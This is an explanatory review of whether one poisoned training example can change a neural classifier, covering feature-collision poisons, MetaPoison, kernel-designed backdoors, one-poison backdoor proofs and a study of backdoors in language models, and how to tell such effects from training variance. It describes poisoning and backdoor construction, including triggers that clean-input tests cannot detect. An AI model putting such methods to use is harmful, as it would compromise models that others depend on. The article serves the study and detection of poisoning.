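# Can one poisoned training example change a neural classifier, and how can its effect be told from ordinary training variance?

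## The question, and what a trained classifier depends on

In data poisoning, someone inserts or alters training examples to change how a machine-learning model behaves after training. The model is often a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Attackers usually poison many examples, but one among thousands can be enough. Experimenters have changed a neural network's prediction on a chosen image with a single crafted training image. Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one isn't enough to show that the crafted image caused the change, because even two networks trained on identical data disagree on some inputs.

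A poisoned example is a training example that someone inserted or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. Every other training example is benign, including a photograph that an annotator mislabelled by accident, regardless of its effect on the model. The target is the test input whose prediction the poisoner wants to change.

### How one example enters the weights

A neural classifier uses its input and a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each class, then predicts the class with the highest score. For each training example, a loss function turns the scores and the correct label into one number, which is small when the correct class scores well above the others. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the dataset small.

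The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. The gradient of an example's loss is the direction, in the space of all weights, in which that loss rises fastest. At each step the program draws a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (average gradient over the batch)

An example therefore acts on the model directly only at the steps whose batch contains it. With 50,000 examples and batches of 500, that is one step in a hundred, and at that step the example's gradient has a weight of one five-hundredth in the average. These fractions alone don't determine the size of its effect. If the model fits the example badly, its gradient can be much longer than the others in the batch. The example also shifts the weights at which every later gradient is computed, so a small initial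 change can grow or die away.

The scores divide the space of inputs into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. An input's margin for a class is that class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and it indicates how far the input is from a switch. The classifier predicts the class if the margin is positive and a different class if it is negative. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) gives the margin of the correct class as an example of an output to track when measuring a training example's effect. The margin is more informative than the prediction alone because it changes before the prediction does. If a poisoned example lowers the target's margin by 0.2, a target that started at 0.1 changes class and one that started at 5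 does not, even though the example had the same effect on both margins.

A trained classifier also depends on which weights training can change. In transfer learning, the developer takes a network that has already learned from other data and trains only its last layer. In end-to-end training, all layers change. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks especially suited to transfer learning, since an attacker who has a copy of the frozen layers knows in advance how the victim's network will represent the poisoned example. Training only the last layer is usually a convex problem, meaning that the loss has no separate valleys where training can get stuck, so the random choices made during training should matter little if it runs to the end. In end-to-end training, the loss has many valleys, and those choices can affect which one training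 reaches.

### Training as a random map

Those random choices include the starting weights, the order of the data, and the random crops and flips that many programs apply to training images (*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, 2023). A seed is a number that fixes such choices. Training with every seed fixed gives the same network each time, except that some graphics-processor operations add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which can change the result.

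Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, write the trained weights as A(S, O), where A is the learning algorithm, S the dataset and O the optimisation randomness. If S is fixed and O varies, the result is a distribution of models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, build on the same idea. The dataset determines the distribution, and each training run draws one model from it.

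Let D be the clean dataset and z the poisoned example. The question about poisoning is then how the distribution of models trained on D differs from the distribution of models trained on D plus z. One clean model and one poisoned model are single draws from these distributions, and two draws will generally differ even when the distributions are the same.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an example's influence as any chosen measure of the difference between the two distributions of an output, such as the shift in mean, the change in variance, or a distance between the whole distributions. In a toy regression, they found one training point whose removal shifted the average prediction most, and another whose removal shifted the average only modestly but made the prediction vary far more from run to run. A poisoned example of the second kind would flip its target in some runs but not in others.

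For a classifier, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use a difference of probabilities, taken over the randomness of training:

influence = Pr(correct on the test input, trained with the example) − Pr(correct, trained without it)

Loosely, influence is how much including one training example changes a chosen output of the model. An attacker has reason to care about its average over training runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that an attacker who cannot know the victim's seed has to craft an example that works on average across starting weights and batch orders.

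The direct way to measure an example's influence is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example and seeing what changes. For one example, estimating the probability of a given outcome with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, or about a hundred for σ = 0.1. Feldman and Zhang calculate that doing this for every example in a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of runs. Investigating a suspected poisoning takes far fewer, because the investigator already knows which example to test.

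Benign controls are models trained for comparison, either without the poisoned example or with a benign example in its place. A control can also be trained to withstand small changes to its inputs, usually by adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Such a control can be called a "robust benign model", though this is not a standard term.

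Comparisons can also be paired, with two runs that share all their random choices and differ only in the example under study. Pairing fits the narrower question of how this specific model, rather than a freshly initialised one, would have behaved on different data. *MAGIC* (2025) separates this question from the one about distributions. With the seed fixed, the narrower question has a definite answer, but that answer may still mislead because training can amplify trivial changes. A pair that differs in a poisoned example therefore needs to be compared with pairs that differ in a benign one.

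### Three spreads, and a mean

Three kinds of variation are easy to confuse. Training variance is the spread of a model's outputs over repeated training runs on the same data. Sampling variance is the spread over fresh datasets of the same size from the same source. The spread over added examples is the spread when the original dataset stays fixed and only the one extra example changes.

A simple mean shows how much the effect of one example, sampling error and training variance can differ. If 100 values have average 0 and variance 1, and "training" consists of computing their mean, adding a value v moves the mean to v/101. A value of 50 therefore moves it by about 0.5, and a value of 2 by about 0.02. An extra value from the same population would typically move it by about 0.01. The sampling error of the mean, its typical distance from the population average, is 1/√100 = 0.1. The training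 variance is zero because computing a mean is deterministic.

The value 2 caused the whole shift of 0.02, even though the shift is only a fifth of the sampling error. Anyone who repeats the calculation with and without that value will get the same 0.02. Sampling error measures how well the mean describes the population, not how much one value changed this mean. The comparison with ordinary values shows that 2 is unremarkable, with about twice the typical effect, while 50 has about fifty times the typical effect.

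The mean can serve as a classifier that calls every value above it "high" and every value below it "low". The mean is then the decision boundary, and a value's margin for "high" is its distance above the mean. A target at 0.3 starts with a margin of 0.3. Adding a value of 50 to the data lowers that margin to about −0.2 and flips the prediction. Adding a value of 2 instead would not flip that target's prediction, but it would flip the prediction for a target at 0.01. So a flip alone does not show that the added example was poisoned, or even unusual, because the target may already have been close to the boundary.

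Finally, suppose the program that computes the mean makes a random error with standard deviation 0.1 each time it runs. The effect of 50 would still be clear from one run with it and one run without it. The effect of 2 would need about 200 runs of each kind to reach twice its standard error. If the runs came in pairs that shared the same random error, one pair would be enough. Training a neural network is roughly similar, except that sharing a seed does not cancel the randomness as completely.

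The mean is also about as sensitive to outliers as an estimator can be. It is the simplest least-squares fit, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that one outlier can move such a fit arbitrarily far. Adding either 2 or 50 to the same 100 values would shift their median by the same small amount. The effect of one example therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the example.

A neural network has both training variance and sampling variance. Neal and colleagues used the law of total variance to split the variance of a prediction into these two parts. Training variance is the variance across seeds on a fixed dataset, averaged over datasets, and sampling variance is the variance across datasets after averaging the prediction over seeds. At each width, they trained 100 networks by combining ten resampled datasets with ten seeds. Once the networks were large relative to the data, training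 variance shrank with width, while sampling variance levelled off and made up most of the total. These were plain networks with one hidden layer, so the proportions may not hold for modern architectures.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found a similar ordering on five tasks in vision, language and biology, with 200 runs for each source of randomness. Resampling the data varied performance most. Starting weights generally contributed less than half as much variance, and data order contributed about the same as starting weights. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.005 from batch order and 0.012 from the choice of data split. The second figure is based on three splits and rose to 0.031 when the batches were ordered another way, so the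 sources of variation are not independent.

None of these figures measures the effect of adding one example. Neal and Bouthillier resampled their datasets with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the original examples each time and is far too coarse a comparison for a single insertion. Bouthillier's figures also describe performance over a whole test set, which can stay steady while individual predictions change.

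Most training examples have almost no effect on any given test input, but some have a large one. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that had not. They found 1,641 pairs in which one ordinary training image raised the chance of a correct prediction on one test image by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. A poisoned example therefore has to be compared with these influential benign examples as well as with typical ones.

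### What the poisoner wants, and where it shows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning degrades the model's performance on inputs in general. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a small number of chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to respond to an added pattern, the trigger, while classifying inputs without it as usual. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) notes that a backdoor requires more of the attacker, because someone must also add the trigger to the inputs at test time.

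An attack that lowers overall accuracy is the easiest kind to detect, because accuracy on an ordinary test set measures its effect directly. In a small enough problem, one example can do this. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a linear classifier trained on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart. They copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and then adjusted its pixels step by step in whatever direction most increased the loss on a separate validation set. Adding that one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the rate with the mislabelled copy before adjustment. Training variance has little effect here because fitting such a classifier is a convex problem. Sampling variance still matters, since the 15–20% figure comes from illustrative runs and the results varied a good deal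 when the researchers repeated the attack on other random training sets. The added image also made up 1% of the data, a much larger share than one image among 50,000.

For a targeted attack, the useful measurements are the target's margin and how often its predicted class flips over repeated training runs with and without the poisoned example. Test accuracy is nearly useless here, because one flipped target among 10,000 test images changes it by only 0.01 percentage points, and a target outside the test set doesn't change it. Bouthillier and colleagues model the noise from a finite test set as binomial. For a classifier with 95% accuracy on those 10,000 images, that noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points, roughly twenty times the change from one flipped target.

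An accuracy test can miss a backdoor because an ordinary test set contains no triggers. The attacker has good reason to preserve accuracy on trigger-free inputs, since *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) notes that lowering it could make the classifier unusable or give the attack away. The attack success rate reveals the backdoor by measuring the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is added. A benign control model should get the same test, because the trigger may push some inputs into that class even in a model that never trained on it.

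Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared two of these attacks on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. Giving 5% of the images random false labels lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 90.05% to 87.65%. Stamping a small white square on 5% of the images and relabelling those as zeros left accuracy at 90.10%, one test image better than the clean model, and the attack success rate was 98.6%. Each attack used 400 poisoned images, and neither was tested on a neural network. But Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that under certain conditions a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor without significantly affecting performance on the ordinary task.

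## Experiments that inject one crafted image

The simplest way to change a prediction with one training example is to insert the target itself with a wrong label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) call this a "straightforward one-shot attack" in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. If a network is large enough to fit all its training data and is trained until it does, it learns the false label and gives it to the identical target at test time. The random seed hardly matters in this case. If training stops sooner, the attack may fail because the network hasn't learned the false label.

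This shows that one example can flip a prediction, but only through memorisation. It doesn't show how much one example can affect the prediction for a different input, and anyone who checks the labels can spot the error. Researchers have therefore focused on the harder clean-label attack, in which the poison must look like an ordinary, correctly labelled member of its class and the target is a different image. Whether one such poison is enough depends mostly on how many of the network's layers the victim trains.

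### One image and a retrained last layer

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) started with Inception v3, a pretrained image network. They froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. This amounts to fitting a logistic regression to the features that the frozen layers compute. The resulting classifier got 591 of 600 test images right.

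Koh and Liang took each of those 591 target images separately and looked for a change to one training image that would flip the target's prediction. They estimated how each pixel of the training image affected the loss on the target after retraining, moved the pixels a small step in the direction that raised that loss, retrained, and repeated this for 100 rounds. They kept the changes so small that the pixel values would round back to the original ones in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 335 of the 591 targets (57%). Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

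The pixel values barely changed, but the image's features moved about as far as the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. Koh and Liang found that the attack pushed the training image in directions along which the other images vary little. Few other examples constrain the classifier there, so it overfits to the altered one. They expected the attack to be harder with more training data than the 1,800 images they used, which is a small dataset. Ambiguous images were the most effective poisons because their high loss gives them more influence on the weights. One photograph contained both a dog and a fish, and the model gave its correct label only 77% confidence, compared with 90% for the next least certain image.

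Shafahi and colleagues raised the success rate on the same task to 100% with a simpler method, the feature collision. It takes a target t and a base image b from the class that the attacker wants the target to join. If f(x) stands for the features that reach the last layer when the input is x, the poison p is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space, the second keeps it close to the base image in pixel space, and β sets the balance between them. The program alternates between a gradient step that brings the features closer to the target's and a step that pulls the pixels back towards the base. The result still looks like the base image, so a human labeller gives it the base image's label.

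For the last layer, this attack is almost the same as the trivial one. That layer computes a score w·f(x) + c, where w is its list of weights and c is a constant. The sign of the score decides between dog and fish. The scores of the poison and the target can differ by at most ‖w‖ times the distance between their features. Shafahi and colleagues stopped crafting when that distance fell below 3, the smallest distance between any two training images, or after 1,000 rounds. If the distance is below 3 and the poison's score after training is more than 3‖w‖ from zero on the side that matches its label, the target must be classified the same way.

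The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each of which targeted a different test image and added one poison image to the 1,800 clean images. The median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%. Test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 points at worst.

Training variance can't explain that result. At 99.5% accuracy, a clean classifier would misclassify only five or six of the 1,099 targets. Those few probably count as successes that needed no poison, but they barely change the total.

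Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's perfect score depends on the task. The last layer had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every label, including the poison's. When cats were added as a third class, the attack still flipped all 100 targets, because the extra class added weights as well as examples.

### When every layer trains

The same method failed with one poison when Shafahi and colleagues let training change every layer. They started with a small, already trained version of AlexNet, an early image network. They trained it further on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They added one poisoned frog image to the data, hoping to make the network classify an airplane image as a frog.

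Before this further training, the poison and the airplane overlapped in feature space. Afterwards the poison was back among the frogs, and the airplane was still among the airplanes. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the early layers. A feature collision exploits a flaw in those layers, which represent a frog and an airplane alike even though their pixels differ. Training on the poison with the label "frog" pushes the network to correct the flaw, and once it is corrected, the poison no longer affects how the network classifies the airplane. This illustration shows how a single poison can fail, but it used only one pair of images, so it doesn't measure how often that happens.

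To keep the poison and the target together, they blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before crafting. With this watermark at 30% opacity and about 50 poisons made from different base images, roughly 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. That rate comes from 30 trials, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points. Fifty poisons made from a single base image failed, as did fifty without watermarks. Attacks succeeded 70% of the time on the 50 airplanes that the network classified correctly but least confidently, compared with 53% on random airplanes.

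The watermark brings the experiment closer to the trivial case, because almost a third of each poison's starting image is the target. The attack still required dozens of these poisoned images.

### What the angle measures

Shafahi and colleagues also measured how far the decision boundary moved, using the angle between the last-layer weights of a network trained on clean data and those of a network trained with poison. In transfer learning with one poison, the boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees, mostly during the first pass through the data. In end-to-end training, the angle was a fraction of a degree even with 50 poisons. They concluded that in transfer learning the boundary rotates to include the target, while in end-to-end training the boundary stays in place and the target moves across it.

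The proposed mechanism is plausible, but the angles are weak evidence for it. Each transfer run restarted the last layer from random weights. The layer's loss is convex, so the seed would normally matter little, but here the layer had more weights than examples. Many different weight vectors therefore fit the data equally well, and the seed can affect which one training reaches.

The features of 1,801 examples span at most 1,801 directions in a space of 2,048, so at least 247 directions are orthogonal to every training example. Plain gradient descent never changes the weights along those directions, so they keep their random starting values. Shafahi and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so this doesn't hold exactly, but the data still don't determine the weights along those directions. The weights of two networks trained on the same clean images from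 different starting values would probably end up at some angle to each other.

The angle between two clean runs' weight vectors needn't be small. Suppose both runs learn exactly the same component from the data, and each also keeps a random leftover 0.3 times as long. In 247 dimensions, two random leftovers are nearly perpendicular, so the angle between the full weight vectors is about 23 degrees. The true ratio may have been much smaller, particularly if the learned weights grew large during training.

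Shafahi and colleagues do not report whether the clean and poisoned runs shared their starting weights. If they did, the leftover effects of those weights would largely cancel, and most of the 23 degrees would come from the poison. Otherwise, some unknown part comes from initialisation. The angle between two clean runs would have shown how much of the change occurs without the poison, and the angle after adding an ordinary dog photograph would have shown whether the poison's effect was unusual.

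A large angle is also a poor measure of how many predictions change. The rotation averaged 23 degrees, but accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points, so the rotation must have been mostly in directions where ordinary dogs and fish hardly differ from one another. This fits Koh and Liang's observation about directions of low variance.

The end-to-end runs began from trained weights and used a learning rate of 0.0000185, about 540 times lower than in the transfer runs. Adam moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. Ten passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 take about 3,900 steps, so no weight could move much further than 0.07. The common starting point and small steps suppress training variance, which is useful in a controlled comparison, but they also limit how far the last layer can turn for any reason. The contrast between 23 degrees in the transfer runs and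 a fraction of a degree in the end-to-end runs therefore partly reflects the different training procedures.

The decision boundary in the space of images is the set of x for which w·f(x) + c = 0. If the earlier layers change f, the boundary moves even when the last layer's w and c stay the same. It must have moved in every successful end-to-end attack, because the target's predicted class changed while its pixels did not. Measuring the target's margin would have shown the effect in both settings, whichever layer it came from.

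### How much the training setup matters

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested whether published attacks still work after ordinary changes to the victim's training. They ran 100 trials for each setting, each with a random target and a pretrained network chosen at random from ten, whereas earlier experimenters had often run 30 or 50 trials on the same pretrained networks. None of their tests used exactly one poison, but the results show that feature collisions are fragile even with many poisons.

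With 50 watermarked poisons and a setup close to the original, they reproduced the end-to-end attack with a success rate of 92%. They then changed one part of the experiment at a time:

| Change to the experiment | Success of feature collision |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Normalised and randomly cropped or flipped images, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent | 51% |
| Poisons limited to changes of 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel | 7% |
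| Target image mirrored at test time | 7% |
| ResNet-18, a more modern network, in place of AlexNet | 4% |

Feature collisions succeeded only 1.33% of the time against networks trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons. Even without poisoning, a classifier with 94% accuracy, whose errors fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, would put a random image in the attacker's chosen class about 0.7% of the time.

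Transfer learning didn't guarantee success either. With 25 poisons among 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and a frozen network known to the attacker, the attack succeeded 22% of the time. The rate fell to 7% when the attacker had crafted the poisons on a different network. Shafahi and colleagues had more pixels to adjust, because their dog and fish photographs were much larger than CIFAR-10's images. Their main test also didn't strictly limit pixel changes to 8 brightness levels. Their 100% success rate therefore came from a favourable case of transfer learning.

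### One poison in a network trained from scratch

Feature collisions assume that the attacker knows the features in advance. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, instead optimised the poison for the outcome of training. Ideally, they would train a network to the end, measure the target's loss under the attacker's label, and calculate how each pixel of the poison affected that loss. This is impractical over around 100,000 training steps, so they calculated the effect over only two steps. They averaged the result over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarted those networks from new random weights, so that the poison would not depend on a particular seed.

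With only the last layer trained, a single poison made this way flipped all ten targeted fish on the dog-and-fish task. For training from scratch, the researchers chose ten CIFAR-10 birds as targets and crafted poisoned dogs for each. For each number of poisons, they trained six networks per bird with different seeds, or 60 networks in total. Most of the unpoisoned networks they trained for comparison recognised the birds. With 500 poisoned dogs, or 1% of the data, ResNet20 networks called the target a dog 72% of the time. Feature collisions had a 0% success rate in training from scratch, whatever the number of poisons.

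Huang and colleagues report that a single perturbed dog image "can occasionally poison ResNet20". This is the closest result here to a clean-label flip from one image in a network trained from scratch, but the evidence is weak. One success in 60 networks is a rate of 1.7%, and a bird that already lies close to the dog region could be misclassified that often without any poison. Their graph includes a useful control, because its lowest budget, 0.001% of 50,000 images, is half an image and so means no poison. Telling a rare effect from ordinary variation would still take many more runs on the same target, with and without the perturbed image.

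The margin gives a better idea of what a single image has to overcome. Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet20 networks at each of three poison levels and tracked one target bird's margin over "dog". Without poison, the margin ended positive in every network and averaged around 12. With 5% of the data poisoned, it ended mostly negative, at around −6. With 0.5%, or 250 images, it stayed near zero, and the outcome varied by seed. Training and validation accuracy did not visibly differ between the three levels. In another test on the same bird, about half of 300 networks trained on the same 500 poisons misclassified it.

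If the 250 poisons had contributed equally to moving the margin from 12 to zero, each would have moved it by about 0.05. A shift that small would be too small to distinguish from the differences between seeds, and it would flip only a target whose margin was already almost zero. The estimate is crude, because a poison crafted to work alone could move the margin further.

### One-example backdoors

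A single example has to do more to create a backdoor, because it must affect every input that carries the trigger. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, designed backdoor poisons using a simplified model of training. The model approximates a trained network's output as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. Training then reduces to kernel regression, which is a linear fit in a fixed feature space and has an exact solution.

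In that model, the effect of one poison has a short formula. Let the labels be +1 and −1, let g be the clean model's prediction, and let p be a poison with label y. For any input x, let u(x) be the part of its features that no combination of the clean training examples can reproduce. Adding the poison changes the prediction on a test input a by

[u(p)·u(a) / u(p)·u(p)] × (y − g(p))

The second factor is the clean model's error on the poison, and the first is how much of the correction to that error carries over to the test input. If the clean model gives −1 for a poison labelled +1, the second factor is 2, so a test input that also starts at −1 flips if the first factor exceeds one half. In a feature collision, which is also the trivial attack, the poison and the test input have identical features, so the first factor is 1 and the prediction on the test input becomes exactly the poison's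 label.

The first factor can also be larger than 1. This happens when u(p) is short, meaning that the poison lies close to what the clean data already determine but has a contrary label, so the model has to change a lot to fit it. Accordingly, the optimised poisons stayed close to clean photographs and tended to carry a fainter trigger than the test images.

Hayase and Oh tested the designed poisons on a real network trained to tell trucks from deer in CIFAR-10. The trigger was a pattern of faint stripes, so the attack success rate is the share of striped trucks that the network classified as deer. For comparison, they used ordinary poisons, which were random trucks with the stripes added and labeled "deer".

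| Number of poisons | Designed, kernel model | Designed, real network | Ordinary, real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

One designed poison took over the kernel model almost completely, and in the real network it raised the success rate from 5.5% to 11.0%. Some of the striped trucks counted as successes without any poison, so the single example accounts for at most 5.5 points. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of trucks, so the difference is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. It could still reflect training variance, because the table gives one rate per setting and no spread over seeds. Something besides the number of poisons evidently affects these rates, since ten designed poisons scored 72.1% here and 96.3% in another experiment in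 the same paper, a much larger difference than 5.5 points.

The gap between 85.2% and 11.0% probably arises because the simplified model's features stay fixed, as in transfer learning, whereas a real network's features change as it trains. The choice of features for the simplified model also mattered a great deal. When Hayase and Oh computed the kernel from a network's random starting weights instead of its trained ones, ten designed poisons reached only 11.3% in the real network.

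### Recent experiments use more poisons

These one-image results date from 2017 to 2022, and newer large experiments start from dozens or hundreds of poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 100 poisoned documents were not enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 250 were, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

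In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied which test images poisoning can make an image classifier mislabel. They trained 100 clean networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly across all networks and all 40 passes through the training data. They then attacked the images that were classified correctly most and least often. With 1% of the training data poisoned, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the most reliably classified airplanes and 94% of the time on the least reliably classified ones.

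The difference was sharper for feature collisions in transfer learning, where Xu and colleagues used only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. A flip therefore could not be an error that the clean networks already made. With about 25 poisons among 2,500 images, the attack succeeded on 1.2% of the hard targets and 28.4% of the easy ones. In training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the smallest budget they tried was 0.1%, about 50 images. At that budget, a stronger attack flipped 26% of the hard dogs and 66% of the easy ones.

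A target's reliability in clean training is only a rough guide to its vulnerability. Among 200 randomly chosen airplane images, the correlation between reliability and the success of that stronger attack was just −0.14, and on a dataset with 200 classes, reliability did not predict success consistently. Clean networks can also be used to check whether a target is classified as the attacker's class without any poison. When Xu and colleagues compared the classes that an attacker might aim for, they first checked 9,000 combinations of a target and an attacker's class, and the clean model already predicted the attacker's class in 1,135 of them. Without that check, an experimenter would have wrongly counted those cases as successes of the poison. The share would be lower for randomly chosen targets, because half of the targets in this comparison came from the least reliably classified images.

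## Proofs that one example can plant a backdoor

A single feature collision failed once training changed every layer, but its poison had to look like a correctly labelled photograph, and the attacker could not alter the target at test time. Peinemann and colleagues drop both restrictions. Their attacker adds one training example with any input and any label, and later adds a trigger to any input they want the model to misclassify. In August 2025 they posted a proof that this is enough to backdoor a linear model, and they later extended it to networks built from ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

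The attacker doesn't need to see any of the clean training examples. For a linear classifier, it is enough to know the following:

- R, an upper limit on the length of the clean inputs, treated as vectors
- n, the number of clean training examples
- the type of model and the learning algorithm, including C, a constant that sets how much the training loss counts against a penalty on large weights
- B, a limit on the size of the scores that the model gives to clean inputs

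To backdoor a network, the attacker also needs a limit on how fast the network's output changes near the poison. To make a regression model output an exact number, the attacker needs to query the poisoned model.

### How one long example wins

The classifier in the proof has a list of weights f. It predicts class +1 for an input x if the score f·x is at least zero, and class −1 otherwise. Training minimises

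½‖f‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x)

where the sum runs over the training examples and y is each example's label, +1 or −1. An example's loss is zero once its score is on the correct side by at least 1. Until then, the example pulls the weights in the direction yx with a force of C‖x‖, so a long input pulls harder than a short one.

The attacker draws a random direction u and inserts the poison x_p = ru, which has length r, with the label +1. When the number of input coordinates d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√d. The clean examples therefore have only small components along u and influence the classifier weakly in that direction, while the poison's full length lies along u.

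Let τ be a limit on the size of the cosine between u and every clean input. Now suppose that training has reached its optimum and the poison still scores below 1. Three forces act on the poison's score:

- The poison pushes it up with strength Cr².
- Each clean example can push it down with strength at most CτRr, so all n of them together manage at most CnτRr.
- The penalty on large weights pushes it down with a strength below 1.

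If Cr² is greater than CnτRr + 1, the upward push wins. The weights could then still improve, which contradicts the assumption that they were optimal. Solving for r gives the bound:

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

A poison longer than this must score at least 1 in the trained model. A sufficient length always exists because the poison's push grows with the square of r, while the opposing push grows only in proportion to r.

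The trigger is B times the poison, added to the input. Every clean input scores at least −B and the trigger adds at least B, so the total is at least zero and the model predicts +1.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose there are 1,000 clean images of 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 1,000 and d = 784, and let R = C = 1. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed image has a standard deviation of 1/28, or about 0.036, so a limit of τ = 0.15 is 4.2 standard deviations from zero. The cosine for any one image falls outside ±τ with probability about 1 in 40,000, so all 1,000 stay within the limit with probability about 98%.

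With these values, nτR is 150 and r must exceed ½(150 + √22,504), or about 150. The poison must be about 150 times the maximum length allowed for a clean image, and the trigger is B times as long as the poison.

This worst case assumes that all 1,000 images pull against the poison, each at the largest allowed cosine. The average size of the cosine is about 0.028, which would reduce the total from 150 to about 28. Images that the model already classifies correctly by a wide enough margin don't pull at all. The bound also gets worse as the dataset grows. For 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates each, the size of CIFAR-10, the same level of confidence requires a poison about 4,500 times the data radius R.

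Clean data has some component along a random direction, so the poison may reduce accuracy. Peinemann and colleagues bound this loss by assuming that each training example has a 1/n chance of being the poison. The poisoned model's excess error on clean data, relative to the best possible clean classifier, is then at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times its corresponding excess error on the poisoned mixture. For n = 1,000, that factor is 1.001. But the bound only compares the same model's errors on the two distributions, and it doesn't guarantee that either error is small. The sampling assumption also leaves a 37% chance that the training set contains no poison. The evidence that the poisoned model stays accurate in the general case therefore comes mostly from experiments.

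### A direction the data never use

The result is much stronger if the attacker knows a direction in which every clean input is zero, such as a pixel that is black in every image or a word that appears in no email. Then τ is zero and the bound falls to 1/√C. With C = 1 and R = 1, the poison needs to be only about as long as the longest clean input.

For this case, Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned and clean classifiers give identical scores to all clean inputs. Split the weights into a part along u and a part perpendicular to it. The clean examples depend only on the perpendicular part, the poison depends only on the part along u, and the penalty on large weights is the sum of the penalties on the two parts. Training therefore solves two separate problems. The first is exactly the clean training problem, so its solution is the clean classifier. The second has only one example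 in it, and it is easy to solve by hand. When r is at least 1/√C, the result is

poisoned weights = clean weights + (1/r)u

A clean input has no component along u, so the added term doesn't change its score, margin or prediction. But adding α times the poison to an input raises its score by exactly α, so a large enough α will flip the prediction for any input.

The poison moves the decision boundary only in regions that clean inputs never reach. The boundary rotates around the part that runs among the clean inputs, and that part stays fixed. If the clean weights have length 1 and r = 1, the boundary rotates by 45 degrees without changing any clean prediction. This is another reason to distrust the angle between weight vectors as a measure of a poison's effect.

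Peinemann and colleagues checked the theorem by giving their datasets an extra coordinate that was zero for every clean example. They trained the classifiers with a deterministic solver, so training variance could not affect the comparison. On 100 random test inputs, the clean and poisoned models' predictions agreed to two decimal places in every setting. No test on clean inputs could find this backdoor, no matter how many models an investigator trained.

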